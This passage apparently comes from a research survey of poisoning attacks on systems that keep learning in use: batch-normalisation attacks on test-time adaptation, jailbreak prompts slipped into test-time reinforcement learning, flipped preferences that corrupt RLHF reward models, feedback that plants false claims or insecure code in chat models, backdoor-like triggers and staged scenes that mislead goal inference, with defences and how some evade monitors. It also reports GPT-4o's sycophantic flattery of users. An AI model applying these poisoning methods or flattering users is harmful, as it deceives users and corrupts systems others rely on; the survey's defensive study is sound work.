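Image classifiers lose accuracy when conditions change. In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) tested a network that labelled 93% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photos correctly but only 64.8% of photos with heavy artificial fog. Adapting to ten batches of unlabelled foggy photos raised its accuracy above 80%.

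One common way to adapt uses batch normalisation. Many image networks have layers that rescale each internal feature so that its values have a standard centre and spread. If z is the feature's value for one input, the layer outputs

z′ = γ · (z − μ) / σ + β

where μ is the feature's mean, σ is its standard deviation, and γ and β are numbers learned in training. Normally μ and σ also come from the training data and stay fixed. An adapting model recomputes them from the batch of inputs it is currently processing. If fog shifts a feature by the same amount in every photo, the mean shifts too and the change cancels out.

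The other common way is to minimise prediction entropy. For an input to which the model gives class j probability pⱼ, the entropy is

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one class. TENT, a widely used method, recomputes μ and σ, then adjusts γ and β slightly to lower the average entropy of the batch. This makes the model more confident in whatever it already tends to predict. The new μ and σ apply only to the current batch, but the changes to γ and β stay in the model and affect later users.

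### One extreme input

Suppose a batch holds five photos, each from a different user. For one feature, the photos from four honest users have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the fifth photo has the value 5, the mean is 3 and σ is about 1.41. If an attacker instead submits a fifth photo with the value 40, the mean becomes 10 and σ about 15.03. The table shows the normalised value of each honest user's photo before the layer applies γ and β. The last column centres the values on the median instead of the mean.

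| Honest photo's value | Fifth photo is 5 | Fifth photo is 40 | Fifth photo is 40, median used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.41 | −0.60 | −0.12 |
| 2 | −0.71 | −0.53 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.47 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.71 | −0.40 | 0.06 |

The photo with the value 4 goes from above average to below average, even though its owner sent the same picture. The values for the four honest users' photos also end up so close together that later layers may distinguish them less reliably.

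Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) prove in *MedBN* that a single input can move a mean any distance, but a median stays within a limited range as long as the attacker controls less than half of the values. In this batch, the median is 3 whichever of the two photos is fifth.

Real networks are harder to manipulate than this example suggests. Each layer averages over many positions in every image. An attacker also chooses pixels rather than features, so they have to work out which pixels will produce the right shift in the features after many layers.

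### Attacks that need less and less access

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, solved that problem for an attacker with full information. Their white-box Distribution Invading Attack assumes the attacker knows the model's current parameters and can read every other image in the batch, as a malicious insider might. The attacker picks an innocent image and a wrong label for it, then repeatedly adjusts the pixels of the malicious images to make the model more likely to give the innocent image that label.

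Wu and colleagues used batches of 200 images. On ImageNet-C, a collection of photos with artificial noise, blur or bad weather, ten malicious images (5% of the batch) produced the chosen label in 92.8% to 99.5% of trials, depending on the adaptation method. On CIFAR-10-C, which has similar corruptions, attacks using 5% of the batch succeeded only about a quarter of the time, and attacks using 20% succeeded in 83% to 93% of trials. The attack worked through μ and σ alone. Methods that also updated γ and β were only slightly harder to attack.

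Few outsiders would have this much access. Cong and colleagues designed an attack, TePA, for someone who can't see the model's parameters or answers. The attacker knows which adaptation method the model uses and has images resembling its training data. The attacker trains a separate network, called a surrogate, on those images, then crafts new images that mislead the surrogate and sends them to the real model. Against TENT, the attacker crafts images that make the surrogate as uncertain as possible, which pushes the entropy step in a harmful direction.

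They also attacked a different adaptation method, test-time training, in which the model keeps practising a side task on incoming images, such as telling which way up they are. Ten poisoned images cut one such model's accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%. The model adapts to one image at a time and the damage stays in its weights, so a victim does not have to share a batch with the attacker. When poisoned images were mixed with clean ones at a ratio of 0.1, accuracy fell by only 6.13 percentage points.

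Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that earlier work may have overstated the danger. They say a typical attacker cannot see other users' images, and that an evaluation should not let the attacker submit all the poisoned images before other users submit theirs. In their realistic test-time data poisoning (RTTDP) setting, the attacker knows the initial model, which may be a public download, but not its later updates. The attacker keeps a surrogate model up to date by training it to match the live model's answers to the attacker's own queries. A penalty keeps the poisoned images' internal features close to those of normal images, which helps the damage carry over to other users' inputs.

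With poisoned inputs in part of the stream, TENT's error rate on honest users' CIFAR-10-C images rose from 19.72% to 73.86%. Without adaptation, the same network's error rate was 43.81%, so adapting under attack was far worse than not adapting. Error rates barely changed for two more cautious methods, rising from 16.46% to 17.54% for CoTTA and from 16.37% to 17.00% for ROID. When Su and colleagues tested the Distribution Invading Attack under the same rules, it raised TENT's error rate only to 26.04%.

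### A trigger in a clean model

An attack that pushes a whole class of images toward one label can be detected because that label starts to appear too often. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, avoid this by tying the error to a trigger, such as a small patch. Images with the trigger should get the attacker's label, while all others get their usual ones. The attacker knows the initial model but not the adaptation method or anyone else's images. The trigger reaches the model separately, for instance as a sticker on an object that a victim's camera photographs.

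The attacker first simulates the service using their own images. In each round, some images carry the trigger and stand in for victims, some carry adjustable perturbations, and the rest stand in for bystanders. The attacker tunes the perturbations until the stand-in victims get the target label and the bystanders' predictions stay close to normal. Randomly changing the roles each round makes the perturbations work on unfamiliar images too. The attacker then sends the perturbed images to the real service. When they are in the same batch as a triggered image, the model adapts in a way that makes it give that image the target label.

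In 99.9% of the optimisation steps, the direction that favoured one of these two aims worked against the other. Adding the aims together gave a success rate of 37.65% on CIFAR-10-C, while a procedure that prioritised the attack reached 91.03%. Across five adaptation methods and two triggers, success rates ranged from 79% to 96% on CIFAR-10-C, 67% to 93% on CIFAR-100-C and 88% to 97% on ImageNet-C. Without the attack, triggered images got the target label less than 4% of the time.

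The result looks like a backdoor, but the attacker never touches the training process. The model is clean until the attacker's images arrive, so inspecting it before release would not reveal the attack. Unlike a conventional backdoor, this attack works only if the attacker's images and the triggered image are in the same batch.

Label counts stayed close to normal. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between label frequencies with and without the attack was 0.006, compared with more than 0.03 for an older attack on whole classes. Other statistics moved more. On CIFAR-10-C, a score for how consistently the model labels altered copies of the same image drifted by 21.14 on average, compared with 18.08 for a version of RTTDP adapted to the same task and 28.06 for the older attack. A monitor that only counts labels would probably miss the attack, but one that also compares labels across altered copies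 might have a better chance if the operator knows what clean adaptation looks like.

| Attack | What the attacker knows | Attacker share | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution Invading Attack | Current model and all images in the batch | 5% of an ImageNet-C batch | Chosen image gets chosen label in 92.8–99.5% of trials |
| TePA | Adaptation method and similar training data | Ten images | Accuracy of a model using test-time training falls from 76.20% to 41.83% |
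| RTTDP | Initial model and answers to own queries | Part of the stream | TENT's error rate on CIFAR-10-C rises from 19.72% to 73.86% |
| Sample-wise attack | Initial model | Part of the batch | Triggered images get chosen label 67–97% of the time across three data sets |

### How the defences fare

MedBN, the defence that Park and colleagues propose, uses the median instead of the mean as the centre of a layer's values. In the five-photo example, this keeps the photo with the value 4 above the centre. But MedBN still computes the spread by averaging squared distances, so the extreme photo shrinks the differences between the others. Park and colleagues also tried a median-based spread, which defended well but greatly reduced accuracy.

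The sample-wise attack succeeds about 80% of the time against MedBN. Nguyen and Nguyen attribute MedBN's protection mostly to making attacks harder to compute. A slight change to any value other than the median does not move the median, so an attacker who works directly on a MedBN model gets little guidance on which pixels to change. Their attacker avoids this problem by preparing the images on the original model, which uses means instead of medians, and the images also work against the MedBN model.

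Another defence is to start from a robust source model, trained on deliberately misleading images. Wu and colleagues found that such models cut the success of the Distribution Invading Attack on ImageNet-C by about 80% when the batch held eight malicious images. With 32 malicious images, or 16% of the batch, the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

They also blended the batch's statistics with those from training, which an attacker in use cannot change:

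μ̄ = τ · μ(training) + (1 − τ) · μ(batch)

The variance follows the same rule. With τ = 0.6 and a training mean of 3, the extreme photo in the example would move the mean to 5.8 instead of 10. On ImageNet-C, combining this setting with a robust model reduced the attack's success rate to about 20% when a tenth of the batch was malicious, with little loss of accuracy. Relying more on the training statistics also makes the model adapt less, which limits the benefit.

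Filters that discard uncertain inputs catch malicious images designed to have high entropy, but Park and colleagues found that many malicious images have low entropy. In their tests, malicious images made up 20% of each batch before filtering and at least 15% afterwards. The sample-wise attack, using one of its triggers, reached 90% and 96% on CIFAR-10-C against two methods that filter this way.

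Combining several precautions worked better against RTTDP. Su and colleagues began with plain entropy minimisation, which had an error rate of 73.86% under their strongest attack on it. Discarding high-entropy inputs reduced the error rate to 35.86%, and requiring consistent predictions on altered copies of each image reduced it to 20.05%. Adding a slow moving average of the model's weights reduced it to 19.76%, almost the same as the error rate without an attack.

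Nguyen and Nguyen tested their attack on CoTTA, which also uses a moving average. The attack's success rate fell to about 13%, but rose again to about 41% once the attacker blurred, cropped or flipped the malicious images, even without optimising the attack against the moving average. SAFER, a defence described in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), had a similar weakness. It withstood attacks prepared on a surrogate model but failed against an adaptive attacker who accounted for its random alterations of each input.

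A more basic remedy is to keep each user's updates separate. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies a chat model that adapts to one user and discards the changes when the session ends. An attacker can weaken its safeguards, but only in the attacker's own session. However, this separation also prevents the model from pooling what it learns across users. Cong and colleagues note that test-time training performs much better when the model carries its updates forward than when it starts afresh with each image.

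One user's inputs can affect other users even when their data is kept separate, if the system later combines their updates. In federated learning, each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data, and a server averages the changes into a new shared model. *FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by a malicious client that sees only its own data and the shared model. The client uses past versions of the shared model to estimate what other clients will contribute, then adapts its copy on poisoned inputs and submits the resulting update. Averaging spreads the damage to honest clients, whose performance fell substantially in the experiments.

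### Language models that vote on their own rewards

Test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, extends adaptation to language models. For each unlabelled question, the model generates a set of answers, often 64, and takes the most common one as correct. Answers that match it get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The model then trains on these rewards. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which this raised one small model's score on a set of competition maths problems from 24.0% to 37.7%.

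The vote can fail without an attacker. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems across three models and two maths benchmarks. The models learned to solve only 0.7% of problems from scratch and got worse at 21.6%. Once a wrong answer had won the vote for a while, the right one rarely recovered. Overall accuracy can rise despite these losses. On one benchmark, a small Llama model's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1% even though it got worse at 53.8% of the problems. The strongest of the three models got worse at only 0.8% of the same problems, because its votes were mostly right from the start.

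Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of a wrong vote. The sample may be unlucky, or the model may favour a wrong answer. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability ρ, the chance that a vote among m samples differs from the model's true majority is at most

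exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

Taking more samples protects against random errors but makes a bias more likely to decide the vote. If the model is right 40% of the time, a majority vote among 15 samples picks the right answer about 21% of the time, and a vote among 65 samples only about 5%. The model generally cannot detect such a bias without outside help, because a confident majority looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

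An attacker can exploit this tendency to reinforce whatever is already common. Khattar and colleagues added jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to comply with harmful requests, to a set of maths problems, so that 37.5% of the mixture was jailbreaks. The models usually became safer, because they already refused most of these prompts and the vote rewarded refusal. The smallest Qwen model's rate of harmful answers on one set of held-out prompts fell from 27% to 5%. But another Qwen model already complied with 82% of a different set, and training raised this to 94%. The models also improved less at maths. One Llama model reached 18.1% after the attack, compared with 31.5% after ordinary TTRL.

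Adding 50 ordinary requests with no harmful intent to the maths problems raised the same Llama model's rate of harmful answers from 4% to 20%, probably because the training rewarded it for following instructions in general.

A stronger attack combined a harmful request with a maths question in each input, so that the model could earn the reward for the maths while complying with the request. Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful answers on held-out prompts rose from about 1% to 45%, and its maths score fell to 3.3%, below its starting score. A filter that rewarded only numerical answers stopped plain jailbreak prompts in one test but failed against combined inputs, because the responses to those also contain a number.

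This result is close to a worst case because the combined inputs made up all of the test-time data. It doesn't show what an attacker with a small share could do. With a different set of harmful requests, the same model became somewhat more harmful for the first 100 training steps and then returned to normal.

### When a changed label becomes a changed goal

Most of these attacks cause perception errors. If the household robot's camera used a shared, adapting classifier, an attacker's images could make the robot mistake letters for packaging, as the patterned envelope did. If the attack worked only through μ and σ, the robot would recover with the next clean batch.

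An attacker who changed the classifier could change the robot's goal itself if the robot kept learning in use and earned a reward whenever the classifier detected packaging going into the recycling. The altered classifier would change the reward, and the robot could learn to seek out letters and bin them. Armstrong and colleagues' CoinRun agent did learn from a reward function built from images, but that function stayed fixed during training. None of the attacks on image classifiers targeted a reward that kept adapting.

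TTRL comes closer because the model's own output becomes its reward, but a vote on a maths problem measures how often the model agrees with itself, not what a user wants. TTRL would apply directly to goal disambiguation if the model voted on how to interpret an ambiguous instruction. Training would then tend to reinforce the more common interpretation, and an attacker might only need to change the result of a close vote. Khattar and colleagues did not test this, but the lock-in Lin and colleagues observed suggests the wrong interpretation could persist after the attacker had left.

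## Can false feedback or altered surroundings teach a system the wrong objective?

Test-time reinforcement learning rewards a model for matching the most common of its own answers. Most systems that learn what people want rely on human votes instead, and some of those votes may be false. In experiments, false votes have changed which outcomes a system scores highest. Sometimes well under 1% of the data was enough, and sometimes 10% was only partly effective. Attackers can also alter the surroundings in which an agent learns. This usually changes the agent's behaviour but not its objective, though a system that infers its goal from the state of a room could be an exception.

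### From votes to scores

A reward model learns from human comparisons how to score outcomes or answers. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, the two-option choice rule that the trusting robot used. If R(x) is the score of option x, people prefer y to x with probability

P(y ≻ x) = e^R(y) / (e^R(x) + e^R(y))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. With just two options, the best-fitting lead is the logarithm of the ratio of their votes.

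Suppose A beats B by 60 votes to 40, a log-odds lead of ln(60/40), or about 0.41. An attacker can reverse the ranking to 61 to 60 by adding 21 false votes for B, which make up 17% of the new total. An attacker who can flip existing votes needs only 11, because each flip takes a vote from A and gives it to B. A larger honest majority is harder to overturn. If A had won 90 to 10, the attacker would have to add 81 votes, or 45% of the new total.

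Suppose the data set holds 10,000 comparisons of many different options, but only three compare A with B, and all three favour A. Four false votes for B are enough to reverse the ranking. They make up about 0.04% of the data set but 57% of the comparisons between A and B, which is the share that determines their ranking. An operator who looked only at the overall share would conclude that the attack was negligible.

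Real reward models are neural networks that score an option from its features rather than keeping a separate tally for each pair, so votes on similar options also affect its score. Honest votes on similar options can therefore protect an option that people rarely compare, but an attacker can also change an option's score by voting only on similar ones. Some rating systems, such as Community Notes on the social network X, also weight votes by who cast them, so attacking them requires different methods.

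### Poisoned preferences in different tasks

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this connection between similar options in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*. Their attacker cannot change the options but can flip some of the recorded preferences to make the reward model score a chosen target higher or lower than other outcomes. To promote a target, the simplest attack finds comparisons where a very similar option lost and flips the result. A more elaborate attack estimates how each flip would change the trained model's scores.

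In the main experiments, the attacker had to promote the outcome that a clean reward model scored lowest, which was the hardest possible target. Results varied greatly between tasks.

| Task | Share of preferences flipped | Success of the best promotion attack |
|---|---|---|
| Judging how harmless a chatbot's answers are | 0.3% | 100% |
| Recommending products | 1% | 60–70% |
| Recommending products | 5% | 100% |
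| Controlling a simulated hopping robot | 10% | About 90% |
| Controlling a simulated arm or walking robot | 10% | Just over 50% |
| Playing Atari games from images | 5% | Nearly 50% |

The chatbot data set has about 30,000 comparisons, so 0.3% is roughly 90 of them. Wu and colleagues attribute the extreme result to repetition. The data set has a limited range of prompts and answers, so many comparisons involve options almost identical to the target. As in the example with three honest votes, a small group of comparisons decides the score. The result comes from a single run because training was expensive, whereas the other figures are averages over five runs.

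The choice of attack also made a large difference. One version, which started from a pretrained network, almost never succeeded on the simulated robots. No method was best everywhere, and the simple attack often matched or beat the elaborate one. That makes the threat more realistic, since a paid rater could carry out the simple attack without knowing anything about the model. Making a good outcome look bad was sometimes easier than making a bad one look good. For the hopping robot, flipping 1% of the preferences made a good outcome look bad nearly every time.

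A false score matters only if it changes what a system does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a system to produce outcomes that a reward model scores highly. Wu and colleagues trained a language model this way, using reward models poisoned to favor a randomly chosen answer. The language model gave that answer less than 1% of the time without an attack, 93% when 1% of the preferences used to train the reward model were flipped, and 99% when 5% were flipped.

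These attacks are hard to notice because the reward model stays almost as accurate on other comparisons. People also have honest disagreements, so an odd vote may reflect unusual taste. Wu and colleagues tried removing outliers, removing comparisons that the model fitted badly, and ALIBI, which adds randomness to the labels. None of these had much effect on the chatbot attack. ALIBI helped with the hopping and walking robots but not with the arm. Wu and colleagues did not test certified defences, which guarantee a result as long as the number of false votes stays below a limit.

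A poisoned reward model encodes a false estimate of what people want, so these experiments are fairly close to an attack on an inferred goal. The main difference is that the attacker corrupted a fixed data set before training, whereas goal disambiguation uses information that arrives after training. This difference is small for a service that regularly retrains on its users' ratings.

### How many comparisons does a chosen policy take?

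*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* derives bounds on how many comparisons an attacker must add to impose a target policy. It compares RLHF with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without building a separate reward model. Both methods normally discourage large departures from a reference policy, such as the model before this stage of training.

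Suppose first that the attacker supplies all the data. For RLHF, a sufficient number of comparisons is

n = ⌈λ‖ω‖² / ξ⌉

Here ω is a list of reward weights that makes the target policy the best one, λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights, and ξ is a constant of about 0.278. The brackets mean rounding up. For DPO, the number is

n = 2⌈λ(‖θ − θ_ref‖ − √ε)² / 2ξ⌉

where θ and θ_ref are the parameters of the target and reference policies, and ε is how much error the attacker tolerates. The paper proves an upper and a lower bound of this form, though with different values of ε. When ε is small, making the target twice as far from the reference policy roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

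Honest data can make the attack harder. For RLHF, the number of added comparisons that is enough for the attack to succeed grows at most in proportion to the number of honest comparisons, as it did in the vote example. If the honest data already lead to the attacker's policy, the attacker doesn't need to add any. For DPO, the lower bound on the number needed subtracts the number of honest comparisons, since they might happen to help the attacker. With a large honest data set, this bound can fall to zero, which makes it uninformative for a developer.

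The paper also proves that DPO becomes more resistant relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the reference policy. This comparison does not show that DPO is safe. A target close to the reference policy may still be easy to impose, which matters for goal disambiguation because rival goals often produce nearly the same behaviour in familiar situations.

The theory assumes a powerful attacker who knows the environment fully and can write a pair of answers that differ in any desired way. It also assumes that rewards and policies take a simple mathematical form, which large language models do not follow exactly. In the RLHF proof, the attacker's data set repeats one comparison many times. A filter for duplicates would catch this, so a real attacker would have to vary the comparisons and might need more of them.

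### What can one user change by voting?

An ordinary chatbot user can choose prompts and rate the model's answers, but cannot write the answers it trains on. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes how one user might still plant a false claim in the model. The user asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then gives a thumbs-up when it chooses the false one. If the provider later trains on this feedback, the model may repeat the claim to people who never saw the original prompt.

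The random choice is essential because training can't reward a false statement the model never produces, and has little to strengthen if the model always produces it. When asked to choose, Qwen 2.5-7B gave the false statement 47% of the time, Zephyr-7B 68% and GPT-5 43%. The researchers used GPT-5 only for this check and did not try to change it.

They also did not test the attack on a live service. They used scripts to create the attacker's conversations and votes, mixed these with UltraFeedback, a public collection of ordinary preference data, and trained small open models on the result. The published figures are for Zephyr-7B, with Qwen 2.5-7B as a cross-check. A typical mixture had 2,000 examples, 200 of them from the attacker. Most experiments used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which trains a model on separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

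In multiple-choice tests, the attack raised Zephyr-7B's rate of choosing a false claim about an invented animal from 5% to 65%, and its rate for false financial news from 34% to 80.7%. The model also came to choose insecure code in 53% of multiple-choice tests and to write it in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the attack.

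Adding ordinary feedback offered little protection. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. The vote example suggests that this happened because most of the ordinary examples concerned other subjects, so few of them opposed the attacker's claims. Hillel and colleagues also suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the feedback.

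The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 examples, up to 40% of them poisoned, Zephyr-7B went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. Switching from KTO to DPO also reduced the effect, to 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open-ended answers. These figures are far lower than those for KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call the results comparable.

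The success with insecure code is the most relevant result for goal disambiguation. Hillel and colleagues suggest that votes can more easily make a model favour something it can already do than teach it a new fact. Similarly, if a system has two plausible goals, an attacker only has to make it favour one of them. This is only an analogy, because none of the experiments tested whether votes could change what a model infers its user wants.

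Genuine user ratings can also push a model away from what its developers intended. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its chat model GPT-4o because it had become excessively flattering and agreeable. The company's post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that user feedback had probably made the problem worse.

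The GPT-4o incident shows that ratings from ordinary users can affect a widely used model, but OpenAI had changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much the votes contributed. Tests before release had looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Nobody had attacked the model, but if an attacker had voted for flattery, the false votes would have been especially hard to find because many sincere users were voting the same way.

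### Falsifying feedback while an agent learns

Some agents ask for feedback as they learn instead of using a fixed data set. *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, by Yang, Lyu and colleagues, considers an attacker who can intercept the answers. The agent repeatedly asks for a comparison between each new sequence of actions and the same reference sequence, then estimates the reward from the fraction of comparisons the new sequence wins.

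The attacker leaves the feedback unchanged when the agent does what the attacker wants, and otherwise replaces it with feedback that makes the agent's behaviour look worthless. The agent soon prefers the attacker's policy and tries the alternatives less often, so the attacker has less feedback to falsify. In a simulated grid, the attacked agent learned to move down, even though moving right earned an average reward of 0.8 and moving down only 0.2. The number of attacks grew more slowly than the number of sequences the agent tried.

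Yang and colleagues pair this attack with a defence that assumes a known limit on the attacker. Suppose that the agent asks for m comparisons of a sequence and the attacker can alter at most C. If the sequence wins a fraction p of the comparisons, the agent adjusts this to

p′ = p + γ(1 − p), where γ = C / (C + m)

With 100 comparisons and at most 10 false ones, the adjustment raises a winning fraction of 20% to about 27%. Low fractions rise the most, which encourages the agent to keep exploring behaviour that the attacker may have made look bad. But the adjustment never changes the order of two sequences. To prevent false feedback from reversing that order, the agent must ask for so many comparisons that the false ones can barely move the average.

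In the grid, the defended agent took the best action 97.72% of the time under attack, the same rate as an undefended agent that nobody attacked. This is less impressive given the paper's settings, which imply about 8 trillion comparisons for each action in each position, of which the attacker could alter about 5 million, or fewer than one in a million. Human raters could never supply that many comparisons, and a real defender would rarely know how many the attacker could alter.

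### When is a false reward cheap?

Attackers can also change an agent's rewards directly. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) determines when such an attack can succeed with a total change to the rewards that grows more slowly than the number of training episodes. It studies linear Markov decision processes, which are tasks where the reward for an action is a weighted sum of its features and the same features determine what is likely to happen next.

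The test looks for a false set of reward weights that meets three conditions:

- In every situation that the attacker's policy leads to, the action it takes must look better than every alternative by some margin.
- The rewards for the attacker's chosen actions must stay the same.
- The weights must stay within a fixed size.

An attack that needs little interference exists exactly when the largest possible margin is greater than zero. The second condition limits the interference because the attacker then has to interfere only when the agent does something other than what the attacker wants, which an agent that learns well will do less and less often.

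Suppose the household robot has two letters on the table and its reward is 0.4 for each letter it keeps. An attacker wants it to keep only one. The reward for keeping one letter has to stay at 0.4, which fixes the weight on each letter, so keeping both still earns 0.8. The attacker therefore has no easy way to do this. If the reward had a separate weight for clutter, and only keeping both letters caused clutter, the attacker could make the penalty for clutter look large enough for the robot to throw one letter out.

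The connections between features can therefore protect an agent that has no special defence. An attacker may still succeed against a robust task of this kind, but has to keep interfering as training continues.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested their criterion on three simulated control tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a two-legged robot run and balancing a pendulum. They first trained a network to find features that made each task approximately linear. When the criterion predicted that an attack would work, the attack worked in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the task and how they measured success. When the criterion predicted robustness, the attack failed in 88% to 95% of cases.

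Different training runs produced different features, and the same task could test as vulnerable in one run and robust in another. The result therefore applies to a particular representation of the task and may not hold for the original task. A developer could use the test to compare representations before training, but would have to know or guess which policy an attacker wanted.

Falsifying a reward corrupts the objective more directly than most attacks do, though the agent may not infer a goal at all. An ordinary reinforcement learner adopts whatever behaviour earns the most reward. If the rewards are a person's ratings and the agent uses them to estimate what that person wants, falsifying them makes it infer the wrong goal. An agent whose rewards are sensor readings learns a bad policy instead.

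### Changing the surroundings instead of the reward

An attacker who cannot alter an agent's feedback may be able to alter the environment where it learns. In *Spiking Pitch Black* (2022), Xu, Qu and Rabinovich describe an attack that changes how an environment responds to an agent's actions but leaves the rewards alone. The attacker does not know how the agent learns and has no model of its environment. The attacker can only watch the agent's behaviour and adjust physical conditions such as the height of the ground or the strength of the wind.

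The attacker is itself a learning system. One network summarises the agent's recent behaviour, and another part chooses the next change to the environment. The attacker tries to minimise both the difference between the agent's behaviour and the desired behaviour and the total change to the environment. Giving more weight to the second goal makes the attack harder to detect but also harder to learn.

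One experiment used a simulated landscape in which the relative height of neighbouring squares affected how easily the agent could move between them. The attacker wanted the agent to reach its destination along the border instead of by the best route. After 500 episodes, agents using two common learning algorithms had adopted the new route, and those using a third algorithm followed it in about 80% of the relevant positions. The attack altered about 54% of the terrain settings when the attacker ignored the size of the changes, and about 40% when it gave limiting their size the same weight as its other objective.

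In another experiment, a simulated spacecraft was supposed to land between two flags. An attacker who controlled the wind taught it to hover near the right-hand flag instead. Two types of agent learned this after two or three rounds of changes, and a third type after about ten. The first two types still hovered there when Xu and colleagues tested them in the original environment, without the attacker's changes.

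These results show that the agent's policy changed. The agent's reward stayed the same, and the new behaviour may be a habit that made sense in the altered conditions. Showing that the agent had acquired a new goal would require more evidence, such as the agent finding a new way to hover when the flags moved, which Xu and colleagues did not test.

Altered surroundings could change the goal a system learns by making its training ambiguous. Someone who controlled CoinRun's training levels could put the coin at the right-hand end every time. The reward would still be accurate, but the agent would have no evidence to distinguish "get the coin" from "go right".

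Attackers may not need to change anything that matters to the task. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), an attacker could only add messages to an agent's observations. It could not hide real information, change the rewards or affect how the environment worked. The agent could in principle ignore the messages, because they added no information to what it could already observe.

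The messages still had a substantial effect because a neural network processes them together with the useful observations. The attacker practised on many simulated learners and found some messages that disrupted learning and others that improved it by providing helpful features. The attacker could also choose messages during training that later made the agent respond to commands sent through the same channel. This works much like a backdoor, and the agent may follow the commands without any false belief about its owner's goal.

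### Learning preferences from a staged scene

The attack is different if the agent treats its surroundings as evidence of what someone wants. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) gives the example of a fragile vase standing intact in the middle of a busy room. Its owner has probably been walking around it, so a robot can infer that it should avoid the vase too.

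Their method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, considers what the person might have done before the robot arrived. For each candidate reward θ, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to the present scene s₀:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(s₋T) ∏ π_θ(a_t | s_t) · P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

Here T is the number of past steps, s and a are states and actions, and π_θ is how a person with reward θ would tend to act. The sum covers every possible history of that length. The robot then favours rewards that make the scene likely. The experiments used small simulated environments and had no attacker, so what follows is derived rather than tested.

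Suppose the owner has crossed the room five times. On each crossing, an owner who cares about the vase has a 1% chance of breaking it, and an indifferent owner has a 50% chance. The robot initially considers the two equally likely. The chance that the vase survives all five crossings is 0.99⁵, or about 95%, with a careful owner and 0.5⁵, or about 3%, with an indifferent one. If the robot finds the vase intact, it becomes 97% confident that the owner cares.

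Now suppose that the owner does care about the vase, but a visitor smashes it just before the robot arrives. Over five crossings, a careful owner would have had about a 5% chance of breaking it, and an indifferent owner a 97% chance. The robot therefore assigns a 95% probability to the owner not minding broken vases. The trusting robot needed three planted letters to assign 89% to the wrong goal, but here a single act is enough, because the robot treats the scene as the result of all the owner's past actions.

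A visitor can also make an indifferent owner look careful by replacing a vase the owner broke. This becomes more convincing as the robot assumes a longer history. With five crossings, the intact vase favours a careful owner by about 30 to 1, and with ten, by more than 900 to 1, although the visitor has replaced only one vase in either case. A broken vase becomes weaker evidence of indifference over a longer history, since even careful people eventually have accidents.

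As with the letters, the robot's mistake is to assume that the owner was responsible. It could instead allow for some chance that a visitor broke the vase regardless of what the owner wants.

| Robot's initial estimate that a visitor staged the scene | Confidence that the owner does not care, after finding the vase broken |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 10% | 87% |
| 50% | 65% |

A little suspicion does not help much, because an indifferent owner is still a good explanation for the broken vase. A lot of suspicion protects the robot better but again slows its learning. Knowing who has been in the room would help more, because the robot could then discount scenes that a stranger could have arranged and still learn from the others.

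This would be the clearest case of a misinferred goal among attacks on an agent's surroundings. The robot would draw the wrong conclusion about its owner, even though it saw the broken vase correctly and nobody had given it a command. If it later came across an intact vase after the visitor had left, it might take the shortest route and knock the vase over.

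## Can an assistant record an outsider's preference as its user's?

The robot that found a broken vase mistakenly attributed a visitor's action to its owner, and an assistant with persistent memory can make a similar mistake with text. It may read that someone else prefers short answers or a certain weather service, record that as its user's preference, and act on it for weeks. Experiments published in 2026 often produced this error, even when the text correctly stated whose preference it was. Companies have also begun trying to plant favourable notes in people's assistants, although it is unclear how often they succeed.

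### How a remark becomes a lasting preference

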